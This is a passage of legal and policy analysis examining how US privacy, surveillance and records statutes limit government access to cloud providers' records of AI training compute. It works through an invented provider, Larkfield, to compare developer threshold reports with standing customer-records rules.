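Section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, governs what officials can compel. They may require a provider to disclose customer records "only when" they use one of the methods that the section lists. Apart from the customer's consent and a narrow provision on telemarketing fraud, those methods are:

| Legal process | What officials must show | What it can obtain |
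|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, including an administrative subpoena | A statute authorises the subpoena, and the records are relevant to a lawful inquiry | A short list of account details |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Any customer record except contents |
| Warrant | Probable cause | Any customer record, and contents |

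The requirement of an "ongoing criminal investigation" is a serious obstacle for a regulator because training a large model is not a crime. If Congress made it a crime to conceal a run from BIS, prosecutors could seek a court order against a developer they suspected. But they would first need specific facts about that developer, and the obvious place to find those facts is in the provider's usage records, the same records they would be trying to obtain.

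Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. Until 1994, the government could obtain any customer record with an administrative subpoena, and a court order required only that the records be relevant to "a legitimate law enforcement inquiry". That year, Congress limited subpoenas to a list of basic details and raised the standard for court orders. In 2001, it added session times, network addresses and means of payment to the list.

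Officials who obtain records at any of these levels do not have to tell the customer. The provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a court order if the records are unusually voluminous or producing them would impose an undue burden. If officials ask, the provider must also preserve records it already has for 90 days while they seek legal process, and they can renew the request for another 90. The January proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for two years. The Act does not forbid a longer retention rule, because keeping a record does not disclose it.

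The Act probably gives a developer's files less protection than the Constitution does. Section 2703 allows officials to obtain some stored contents with a subpoena if they notify the customer beforehand. After *Warshak* and *Chatrie*, officials who rely on that provision risk violating the Fourth Amendment, so they should get a warrant instead.

Model weights seem to fall within the Act's rules on contents. Those rules cover material that a provider creates by processing what a customer transmits to it, and training on uploaded data seems to fit that description. They apply only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it and has no right to read it for other purposes. According to Lu, the three largest providers restrict their own access to customer data, so their customers should qualify.

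### Commerce's fields beside the subpoena list

The January proposal's identity fields closely resemble the list in section 2703(c)(2). Both use the phrase "means and source of payment", which suggests the drafters chose fields they expected investigators to be able to subpoena. The details the proposal added for training reports match that list much less closely.

| Field in the January 2024 proposal | Nearest item on the subpoena list | Can a subpoena obtain it? |
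|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and address | Name and address | Yes |
| Places from which the customer would use the service | Address | Uncertain |
| Names of beneficial owners | Name, but of the customer | Probably not |
| Means and source of payment | The same words | Yes |
| Telephone number | Telephone number | Yes |
| Email address | Other subscriber number or identity | Probably |
| Internet addresses, with the time of each access | Temporarily assigned network address, session times | Probably |
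| Model of chip | Types of service used | Probably |
| Existence of a training run | None | No |
| Estimated number of operations | None | No |
| Expected start and completion dates | None | No |
| Protection of weights, and past breaches | None | No |

Beneficial owners are hard to fit within the list because it covers details "of a subscriber to or customer of" the service. If a company rents the chips, the customer is the company, not a person who owns 30 per cent of it. An investigator could look up the owner elsewhere or ask a judge for an order.

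Total compute is the most important figure for a threshold rule, and officials might try to reconstruct it from details on the list. Suppose a developer rents 2,500 machines for 60 days, and each machine has eight chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second apiece. If "types of service" shows the kind of machine and "session times and durations" shows that each machine ran for 1,440 hours, officials can work out that the developer used 28.8 million chip-hours, or at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

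That calculation depends on treating a machine's two months of unattended work as a session. Congress put "session" beside telephone connection records, where it more naturally means the time a person spends connected. The rest of the list includes the types of service a customer used and how the customer paid, but not how much the customer used or paid. Since Congress deliberately replaced access to every record with access to a few, a court should hesitate to add to the list.

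The better reading is that the total number of operations or chip-hours falls outside the subpoena list. Officials could subpoena an account holder's name and probably the kind of chip the account rented, but they would need a court order or a warrant for the total. The Constitution, by contrast, gives a usage total no more protection than a name.

The same problem arises if officials subpoena the name of every customer who used more than 20,000 chips. Names are on the list, but a provider that answers also reveals that each of those customers used more than that number. A customer could fairly object that officials had obtained an unlisted record by how they worded the request.

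### Can a regulation order reports anyway?

BIS would defend a provider's report on foreign customers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind the January proposal. During a declared emergency, IEEPA lets the President require "any person" to keep records of transactions involving foreign interests in property and to report "complete information" about them. The Treasury already uses this power to make companies report property they freeze under sanctions, generally within ten business days. BIS could argue that Congress would not have granted such a broad power and then exempted the cloud industry without saying so.

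That is a serious argument, but the customer has a better one. Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act nine years after IEEPA and addressed this kind of disclosure specifically. It banned providers from giving customer records to agencies and listed the exceptions, which do not include reports required by regulation. Courts normally prefer the more specific statute and try to read two statutes so that both have effect. They could give both effect here by letting BIS use IEEPA to require providers to keep records, while requiring BIS to follow the Act's procedures to obtain them.

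The child-abuse exception supports the customer's position. Congress requires providers to report abuse images they know about, and it also amended the Stored Communications Act to permit those reports. If a reporting duty were enough to lift the Act's ban on disclosure, the amendment would have been unnecessary. Congress added it even though the centre that receives the reports is formally a private organisation. BIS could reply that Congress was only being careful, but BIS would still have to rely on a general power in an older statute, whereas Congress permitted the abuse reports through a specific amendment.

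The executive branch has read the ban strictly. In 2008 the FBI asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether it could ask a telephone company, before sending a formal demand, if a certain number belonged to one of its subscribers. The office advised that the company could not answer. If even the fact that a number belongs to a subscriber is a protected record, so is a report that names a company and describes its training run.

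BIS might also cite section 2703(e), which protects a provider from lawsuits when it supplies information in accordance with a "statutory authorization". However, the provision refers to authorisations "under this chapter", meaning the Stored Communications Act, and IEEPA is not part of that Act. A separate defence protects a provider that relies in good faith on a statutory authorisation. That defence might save a provider from paying damages for obeying BIS, but it does not give BIS the power to demand the report.

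In the preamble to the January proposal, BIS gave only a general answer to privacy concerns. It had asked for comments in 2021 on European and Californian privacy law, and some of the 21 responses urged it to respect those laws. BIS replied that its rules were consistent with "national and international obligations", either because the information was unprotected or because the collection fell within "relevant exemptions". Neither reason is enough for training reports under the Stored Communications Act, because the Act protects even a customer's name and BIS would still have to identify an exemption. BIS also wrote that providers could share threat information with the government "consistent with applicable law", which leaves the Act's ban in place.

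A court would probably hold that BIS cannot order routine training reports from public cloud providers without new legislation. The question is closer for a foreign customer's basic identity details, since the government could obtain them anyway with an administrative subpoena under IEEPA. For American customers, BIS would have to rely on another power, such as the Defense Production Act, which is as general as IEEPA and even older. Lu thinks the Constitution treats objective compute measurements more leniently than subjective assessments, but the Stored Communications Act does not, so a provider may need an exception to the Act even to report a count of chip-hours.

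The Stored Communications Act would still allow several parts of the January proposal. A provider could send BIS its written identification programme, since that describes the provider's own procedures. It could probably also report how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. The proposed annual certification would have required the provider to explain how each failure was resolved, and that explanation would have to leave out anything identifying the customer. An agency could ask how many accounts crossed a compute threshold in a quarter, although the number might identify the accounts if there were only one or two.

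BIS could try to use the consent exception by requiring providers to get each customer's agreement to the reports. New York's notice to short-term rental hosts relied on the same idea. A customer would reply that agreement is not voluntary if the government forbids anyone to rent chips without it. If such agreement counted as consent, any agency could remove the Act's ban on disclosure by rewriting providers' contracts. Requiring the developer to file the report itself would be safer.

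### What Congress did for bank customers

Congress dealt with the same conflict differently for banks. Under the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which Congress passed in response to *Miller*, a federal agency that wants a customer's records generally has to send the customer a copy of its demand and explain the purpose. The customer then has 10 days from personal delivery, or 14 days from mailing, to ask a court to block the demand. The agency must show reason to believe the records are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry.

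That procedure does not apply to routine reports. The statute does not let a bank withhold information it must report under "any Federal statute or rule promulgated thereunder". A bank can therefore file a report on a $10,000 cash deposit without giving the customer notice or a chance to object. The exemption expressly covers agency rules. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act eight years after writing this exemption and included nothing similar in it.

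Each statute gives customers some protection that the other lacks. A bank customer usually learns about an individual demand and can contest it, while a cloud customer may never learn that an agency has subpoenaed its account details. But a cloud customer can argue that a routine report is illegal, whereas a bank customer cannot stop one. The bank statute also covers only individuals and partnerships of five or fewer people, while the Stored Communications Act also covers companies. This matters because nearly every developer that could afford a large run is a company.

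If Congress wants cloud providers to report training runs, it could copy the bank exemption and permit any report that a federal rule requires. This would be simple, but it would let every agency with a general reporting power order disclosures about cloud customers. The exception for child-abuse reports is a safer model because it covers one kind of report to one recipient. A similar exception for compute could permit providers to send BIS a customer's identity, chip-hours and rental dates once the customer crossed a threshold fixed by law. All other records would stay under the existing rules.

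### National security letters

Section 2709 of the same Act separately allows a senior FBI official to demand customer records from a provider without a judge's approval, by sending a national security letter. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. The letter can also forbid the provider to tell the customer, although the provider can ask a court to review that order.

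These letters would be of little use for enforcing a compute threshold. BIS cannot issue them. In its 2008 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the FBI could use them to obtain only a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. Since 2015, each letter has also had to specify a particular person, entity, telephone number or account, so the FBI cannot ask for every customer above 20,000 chips. Section 2709 applies to communication services, so a company that rents out only processing power could argue that it does not have to comply.

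A letter could still help in a narrower case, where counterintelligence agents suspected that a foreign spy service was behind one account. They could ask who had opened the account and how long ago, but they would need another method to find out how much computation it had used.

### Section 702 and foreign developers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect far more than account details, but only on targets abroad. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures to a special court, which can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct American providers to help it collect information from foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States. No judge approves individual targets.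 The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and agencies identify them by details such as an email address or telephone number.

Remote computing services are among the providers that must comply with section 702 directives. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, after the surveillance courts ruled that one company fell outside the old definition. The New York Times reported that the company ran a data centre. The operator of a private cluster that doesn't serve the public might therefore have to comply with a directive, even though the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply to the cluster.

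Section 702 is of limited use for monitoring compute because collection must serve an approved purpose. A law firm's article, *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, lists the approved subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. A foreign government's AI laboratory could fit within them, and an agency might then obtain its messages and any stored files that the provider could decrypt. A private company abroad that was only training a large model would be a doubtful target. Agencies may not target an American developer. They also could not use section 702 to request a list of every foreign customer above a chip threshold, because they have to choose a target before they collect.

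Congress let section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. The law keeps existing directives and providers' protection from lawsuits in force until the directives expire, and the surveillance court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying one. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, points out that the court settled this question in 2008, when it ruled against Yahoo for refusing to obey a directive after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed. The court approved the current procedures on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he urged Congress to renew the law before providers began refusing to comply.

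By early December 2026, Congress had not done so. The House voted 235–191 in April to renew it to 2029, but the Senate voted 52–47 in June against taking up the renewal. Supporters then hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still working on that bill in the first days of December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

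If Congress does nothing before the current approval expires, the government will generally have to seek a separate order for each target under the older part of FISA, which requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A laboratory run by a foreign government could meet that test, but a private foreign company that only rents 20,000 chips usually would not.

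## Checking what officials may do with a filed report

The Stored Communications Act does not apply to a report that a developer has already filed. An official with access to the government's database can usually read the report without legal process, and some statutes that limit such access are weak.

### Why reading a file is rarely a search

The Fourth Amendment mostly regulates how the government obtains information. If a threshold report passes the *Morton Salt* test, the government has lawfully obtained every fact in it, and the developer can hardly expect to keep those facts from it. An official who opens the report a year later learns only what the developer has already disclosed.

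Courts have applied similar reasoning when one agency passes information to another. In *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), the National Security Agency had intercepted a Detroit lawyer's overseas telegrams without a warrant and given summaries to the FBI. The Sixth Circuit treated the interception as lawful and held that the FBI needed no warrant to receive the summaries. The count of training operations in a threshold report is much less private than those telegrams.

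A challenger could also cite *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld New York's computer file of everyone prescribed certain dangerous drugs. The Court noted that the state destroyed the prescription forms after five years and let only about 40 officials see the data. It expressly left open whether a system without such safeguards would be constitutional. But the case concerned patients' medical privacy, so a company reporting on its own computers could make little use of it.

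### When a query may need a warrant

The main authority on the other side comes from a terrorism prosecution in New York. In September 2011, agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 15 years. The government revealed only later that some of its evidence derived from communications it had collected without a warrant under section 702, which also captures foreign targets' correspondence with Americans.

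In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that this incidental collection was lawful, but that a later search of the stored messages for a particular American is a separate Fourth Amendment event and must itself be reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. Police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look through it. The volume of messages collected under section 702 also made the programme look more like a dragnet, and queries let officials investigate an American without any reason to suspect a crime. The court thought it mattered "who is querying what database". An FBI agent who checks the FBI's own files is doing traditional police work, but searching a much larger intelligence database raises harder questions. The record didn't contain enough information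 to answer them, so the court sent the case back.

The district judge, LaShann DeArcy Hall, held in December 2024 that a query about an American presumptively requires a warrant, and a declassified version of her opinion appeared the next month, according to Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries*. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, but agents had run the queries over many months, and she found it inconceivable that getting a warrant would have frustrated their aims. Hasbajrami still lost because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith.

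A critic wrote in Lawfare that her ruling "stands alone". The special court that supervises section 702 held in 2024 that these queries do not need a warrant. The Congressional Research Service listed a second appeal in Hasbajrami's case as pending in March 2026.

The reasoning in *Hasbajrami* fits business reports poorly. In that case, the government had collected private messages without asking Hasbajrami for them, and it would ordinarily have needed a warrant to obtain them. A developer, by contrast, writes its report for officials to read and can object before filing it. If the Fourth Amendment did not protect the number of operations when the developer reported it, a later query does not intrude on a protected interest.

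The argument is stronger if the database contains more than reports. If BIS held developers' model weights or internal messages, a query could expose material that no official had examined. The Second Circuit's distinction between databases would also matter. BIS staff searching the quarterly filings BIS itself collected would resemble the FBI checking its own files, while an FBI agent searching BIS's collection for a named researcher would be closer to what troubled the judges. Even then, *Hasbajrami* would be an uncertain precedent, and a developer would do better to look for a statute.

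### Millions of reports, tens of millions of searches

The Bank Secrecy Act database shows how widely officials can use compelled reports when few legal barriers remain after filing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the number of reports that banks, other businesses and individuals filed that year:

| Type of report | Filed in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cash transactions above $10,000 at financial institutions | 21.5 million |
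| Suspicious activity | 4.8 million |
| Foreign bank and financial accounts | 1.8 million |
| Cash payments above $10,000 to other businesses | 420,400 |
| Cash and similar instruments crossing the border | 132,400 |

These add up to about 28.7 million reports. Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search them through FinCEN's tool, and did so more than 2.52 million times during the year. Some federal agencies also have the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61.38 million searches. The two totals together come to about 175,000 searches a day, 96 per cent of them outside FinCEN's tool.

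Officials look at few cash reports, and they mostly use them to learn more about people they are already investigating. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5.4 per cent of the reports from 2014 through 2023. In fiscal year 2025, about two-thirds of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened had a main subject who appeared in a cash report. Only about 1 per cent of its investigations began with one, by calculation from FinCEN's figures.

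Compute reports could be used in the same way. BIS might collect them to assess national defence, and investigators might later consult them in a tax, immigration or competition case against a developer. Each use could be legitimate, but the developer would not have known about it when filing.

### What the auditors found

FinCEN requires agencies to sign an agreement before they can access the data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) examined how well this worked, mainly as of 2019. About 14,000 people outside FinCEN could then search the database directly. Another 11 agencies had received full copies of the data and given about 35,000 users access. Most of these agencies downloaded encrypted files, but two received hard drives.

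FinCEN began handing out whole copies in 2005. It could not produce a record of why it had decided to do so or of how it had reviewed each agency's request. Its policy required it to reconsider every agency's need at least once every five years, but the auditors found no evidence that it had. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had a copy for more than ten years without a signed agreement. FinCEN ended that access in 2022. Staff from 11 agencies had also searched the database at FinCEN's offices without agreements.

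Some existing agreements were badly out of date. Thirty-two dated from before 2001 and lacked newer terms, such as FinCEN's right to inspect an agency's compliance on site. FinCEN's lists of which agencies had access were also inconsistent. FinCEN accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations and said it had since updated more than 70 per cent of its agreements, though the auditors had not verified the changes. The auditors plan a further report on how FinCEN monitors the use of the data, so these findings show poor control over access but do not prove misuse.

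FinCEN's newer database of company owners has tighter controls because the Corporate Transparency Act requires them. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), an agency must sign an agreement and explain how it will protect the data, and its head must certify these arrangements. The system records who ran each search, when, and why. FinCEN reviews a sample of searches every month for weak justifications or unrelated search terms, disables accounts after 90 days without use, and must audit each agency every year. Its monthly reviews had found no problems by March 2026.

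However, a year after FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting, the database still held about 16.4 million reports, only about 15,000 of them from foreign companies. Officials could search all of the reports. FinCEN told GAO that it would finalise the exemption before deciding what to do with the reports it no longer requires.

The companies that answered BIS's survey in January 2024 are in a similar position, because revoking Executive Order 14110 did not by itself require BIS to delete their answers.

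### Which confidentiality clause applies

The protection for a compute report depends on the statute used to collect it. Reports under the September 2024 proposal would have been covered by the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause, section 4555(d) of title 50 of the US Code. The clause applies if the President considers the information confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. It bars disclosure unless the President lifts the ban for national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

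The clause does not define "disclose". A developer would argue that BIS discloses a report by sending it to the FBI. The government could answer that both agencies are in the executive branch and that Congress meant only to keep the information from outsiders. The developer's reading is more natural, but it depends on one undefined word. The clause also does not limit how BIS uses the report internally. BIS enforces export controls too, and the same staff could use a developer's description of its security to start an export case against that developer.

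The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows even more sharing within government. Its confidentiality clause, section 4820(h), bars public release of information that BIS obtains through export licensing, reporting and enforcement, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. But the same clause requires federal officials who have information relevant to export enforcement to give it to the agencies responsible for that work, subject to protections for intelligence and police sources. BIS may share licensing and enforcement information with other agencies case by case, and congressional committees can request it. Moving threshold reports into the export-control system would therefore make them easier for other agencies to obtain.

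The January 2024 proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which contains no comparable confidentiality clause. The confidentiality of a provider's report on a foreign customer would have depended on whatever protection BIS wrote into its regulations and on general laws, such as the one that punishes officials for revealing trade secrets.

The Privacy Act of 1974 does not help most developers either. It bars agencies from disclosing personal records without written consent unless an exception applies, but it protects only individuals who are US citizens or lawful permanent residents, so a company has no rights under it. A researcher named in her employer's report may also lack protection, because the Act's disclosure rule covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or identifier. If BIS retrieves reports by company, the rule does not cover them,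 even when they name her.

Even for a protected individual, the exceptions are wide. Agency staff may read a record if they need it for their work. An agency may also share a record for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the reason for collecting the record, if the agency has announced that use in a public notice. Another exception covers written requests from law enforcement agencies. FinCEN's notice, last revised in 2014, described its routine uses so broadly that the Treasury Office of Inspector General thought the public might not realise that FinCEN was giving agencies copies of the entire database.

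In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, as far as the law allows. The exact wording of a confidentiality clause therefore matters more than an agency's habits or promises.

### A strict tax law and a new purpose

Section 6103 of the tax code is much stricter. Congress tightened it after the Watergate scandal, in which the Nixon administration tried to use tax records against its opponents. The section makes tax information confidential, for companies as well as individuals, and defines disclosure as making it known to any person in any manner. Other agencies can obtain it only under specific exceptions. One lets the IRS give investigators certain information for a criminal case unrelated to tax. The investigators' written request must include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under which they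 are investigating, and why the information may be relevant.

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to use this exception to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people suspected of being in the country unlawfully. Two lawsuits in Washington, D.C., then challenged the arrangement, and their results appear to conflict.

Immigrant groups brought the first challenge, which targeted the agreement itself. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, a D.C. Circuit panel refused to block the agreement, in an opinion by Edwards (2026). According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, the February ruling found that the exception clearly allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. The exception had not been used for immigration enforcement on this scale before, but Congress had written it broadly enough to cover criminal immigration cases.

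The second suit, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, challenged how the IRS handled the requests. In the summer of 2025, ICE asked for the latest addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS sent back 47,289. The IRS computers accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, whether or not it was a real ZIP code, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) adds that the IRS processed entries such as "unknown address", and that ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million people.

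Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the procedure in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* reports that in February 2026 the IRS told the court it had wrongly supplied additional address information in fewer than 5 per cent of the matched cases, when ICE's own was incomplete. The judge's count was much higher because it included every disclosure the IRS had made without confirming that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* quotes her putting the number of violations at about 42,695, which is nine in every ten records shared.

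On September 8, 2026, a different D.C. Circuit panel upheld her order. Judge Pillard wrote that the procedure reviewed millions of records automatically, without any way to check that each request met the law's conditions. When the government complained that the order would hinder law enforcement, Pillard replied, "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court". FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the panel also approved a requirement that the IRS notify the district court before disclosures, in notices it may file under seal.

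The two rulings are compatible. The IRS may answer valid requests for addresses, but a request is valid only if it includes the details that Congress required. The procedure remains blocked while the second case continues. A second federal judge has also blocked the sharing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). An appeal in what appears to be that case was still active in late July, when the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) filed a supporting brief.

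The tax law held up in court because the judges could compare each request with a list of conditions. Neither the Defense Production Act nor the Export Control Reform Act contains such a list for requests from other agencies. If BIS sent its compute reports to ICE to help find foreign researchers, a court would have to decide what "disclose" means, or whether the case-by-case sharing clause covered the transfer.

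Even under the strict law, ICE had the addresses months before the first court order, and a court cannot erase its officers' knowledge of them. The taxpayers' groups also learned of the agreement in time to sue, whereas a developer might never learn that another agency had read its report.

### Restoring a gate after filing

A drafter can make officials justify their access even though the government already holds the report. This also helps the reporting rule itself, since the Eleventh Circuit mentioned the limits on access when it upheld the company ownership reports. Six provisions would do most of the work:

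1. The statute should list the purposes for which officials may use the reports, and apply that list within BIS as well as to any agency that receives them. "National security" alone is too broad to exclude much. A purpose such as "assessing the security of models trained above the threshold" gives a court something to enforce.
2. It should define disclosure to include giving a report to another federal agency. Each request should name the developer, the law under which the agency is acting and the reason it needs the report.
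3. Any other use should require a judge's approval, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. The tax code already requires a court order before investigators can see a taxpayer's own return in a criminal case unrelated to tax. The Corporate Transparency Act likewise requires state and local police to get a court's authorisation before they seek ownership data.
4. BIS should keep the reports in one system and not hand out copies of the whole collection. The system should record every search, with the official's name, the time and the reason, and someone outside BIS should review the log.
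5. Each report should have a deletion date, perhaps five years after filing, with an earlier date if Congress repeals the duty or a court strikes it down. The deadline belongs in the statute, because federal records law otherwise prevents an agency from destroying records without the National Archives' approval.
6. Developers should receive notice when another agency obtains their report, with a delay if notice would endanger an investigation, and should be able to sue over unlawful sharing. The Defense Production Act's criminal penalty is no substitute, because it depends on the government prosecuting its own officials.

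These controls would take far less work for compute reports than for bank reports. If 15 companies each filed every quarter, BIS would receive 60 notices a year, plus the answers to its follow-up questions. FinCEN checks only a sample of searches in its ownership database, but a reviewer at BIS could probably read the reason given for every search of the compute reports.

The third provision involves the hardest choice. If a report contained signs that a developer was secretly working for a hostile government, making BIS wait for a judge before telling the FBI could delay an urgent investigation. A drafter could let BIS immediately send the FBI the developer's name and a short description of the concern, but require a judge's approval before the FBI reads the full report.

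## Applying the tests to one cloud provider

Larkfield is an invented cloud provider, as are all the figures about its business. It has 50,000 business accounts, of which 400 rent at least 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, and six perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a year. Larkfield rents to anyone who signs up and pays, bills by the hour and does not look at its customers' files.

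### The arithmetic of one crossing

One of the six customers rents 20,000 accelerators. Each is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

Larkfield's invoices show the number of accelerators and the hours, but not the speed at which they ran, which was 40 per cent of full speed. If Larkfield assumed full speed, it would put the crossing at day 58. A rule that relies on invoices therefore has to specify what speed the provider should assume. Larkfield's count of six assumes 40 per cent. At that speed, a customer with 1,000 accelerators would reach about an eighth of the threshold in a year, and would need about 7,900 to cross it in that time.

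Larkfield also counts all the computation an account does, while a threshold report concerns a single training run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that developing a model may take two to four times the computation of the training run, because developers test and revise their designs. At the upper estimate, an account could reach 10²⁶ operations even though its largest run used only 2.5 × 10²⁵. Suppose four of Larkfield's six customers each trained a model above the threshold, the fifth answered users' queries, and the sixth ran many smaller experiments.

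### The two designs side by side

Under a threshold report, four developers would each tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about their own run. A short form would do well on the report checklist, because each developer already has the facts and would file rarely. If the law required Larkfield to file instead, Larkfield would send six reports, including two about customers that had trained no such model. Larkfield probably could not lawfully send any of the six without a change to the Stored Communications Act.

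Under a standing customer records requirement, Larkfield would keep identity, payment and usage records on all 50,000 accounts, and BIS would hold none of them until it made a demand. The duty to keep the records is probably constitutional if officials must use legal process to see them. Larkfield would need a chance to seek review of each demand before complying. It would not become a government agent as long as it searched only its own billing system.

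| Question | Threshold report by the developer | Standing customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data does the government hold from the start? | That of four developers | Nobody's; Larkfield holds records on 50,000 accounts |
| What must officials show for each later look? | Usually nothing, unless the reporting statute requires it | Relevance for a subpoena for basic account details; specific facts in a criminal investigation for usage totals; probable cause for files |
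| Who can object, and when? | The developer, before it files | Larkfield, before it complies; the customer, if it learns of the demand |
| Which records could need a warrant? | None in a short report; weights or private files if BIS asks for more | Code, training data and weights; perhaps customer-written logs and very detailed power readings |
| What can the agency do if its purpose changes? | Reread the reports and perhaps share them, unless a statute forbids it | Make a new demand that meets the test for that record |

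The customer's position under standing records is weaker than the table may suggest. Officials need not tell a customer about a demand for account records. Even when they use a subpoena or court order to get stored files, section 2705, the U.S. Code's *Delayed notice*, lets them postpone notice for up to 90 days if notifying the customer could harm the investigation. A customer who later learns of a wilful violation can sue the United States under section 2712, but must first present the claim to the agency within two years. A successful claimant can recover actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

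A broad demand would also mostly reach customers who had not crossed the threshold. If BIS asked Larkfield to name every account with at least 1,000 accelerators, 394 of the 400 names it received would belong to such customers. Egan and Heim would reserve detailed identity checks for customers near or above a compute threshold, but they suggest collecting much more about each of them, including directors' names and the home addresses and dates of birth of key personnel and owners. This would spare most of Larkfield's customers, but for the rest it would raise Justice Powell's concern about individuals' private lives.

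### A run split between two providers

A developer trains a model on 20,000 of Larkfield's accelerators for 87 days. It then copies the partly trained weights to a second provider and continues for another 87 days on the same number of accelerators. The whole run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but each provider counts only 6 × 10²⁵.

The developer must still file a threshold report if the rule counts the whole run wherever it takes place. If a dishonest developer didn't file, a reporting duty on the two providers would not expose the omission, because neither provider would have seen the run cross the threshold.

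Standing customer records contain both halves of the evidence, but BIS has to know which two accounts to compare, and the developer might have opened them in the names of different companies. A subpoena can obtain a customer's bank account number, so officials could discover that the same bank account had paid both bills. They would still need a court order to get the usage totals, which requires a criminal investigation.

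The providers could look for split runs themselves, since the Stored Communications Act lets one private company give customer records to another. Egan and Heim warn that competitors who share such information may break antitrust law. They point out that federal authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and that two companies can use cryptography to find the customers they have in common without exposing the rest of either list. BIS would still need authority to receive the result. Egan and Heim also propose that providers set internal warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Each half of this run would trigger only the first warning.

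If the rule assumed that accelerators ran at full speed, each provider would calculate 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and report the run. Providers would also report more customers whose actual computation was below the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of computation as well as the total, so that a provider would notice a customer renting enough machines to reach the threshold, even if the customer left before reaching it. This would also flag customers who rented a large cluster for only a week.

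Heim and colleagues doubt that splitting a run among providers is practical for the most advanced models. They reason that each new generation needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below a threshold set just above existing models. Their argument works for a run of 10²⁷ operations but not for this one, which exceeds the threshold by only 20 per cent.

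### A foreign customer

A company with no American office rents Larkfield's 20,000 accelerators for 145 days. The company probably has no Fourth Amendment claim, but BIS may struggle to make it report. The September 2024 proposal covered only US persons, and a fine would have little effect on a company with no staff or property in the United States.

BIS has more influence over Larkfield. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to supply computation above the threshold until the developer proved it had notified the government. This would avoid the Stored Communications Act, because the developer would send the report and show Larkfield a receipt, and Larkfield would give the government nothing. The government would need separate legal authority to require Larkfield to withhold service, and Larkfield might lose customers to foreign competitors.

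If Larkfield kept standing customer records, it would already have the company's name and bills. The Stored Communications Act protects "a subscriber to or customer of" a service and does not exclude foreigners, so it would restrict BIS more than the Constitution does. Under the U.S. Code, Larkfield can also ask a court within 14 days to cancel a demand for stored files if complying would risk breaking the law of a foreign government that has a qualifying data agreement with the United States. It could not make this objection for an American customer. While the court decides, Larkfield must preserve the files but normally need not hand them over.

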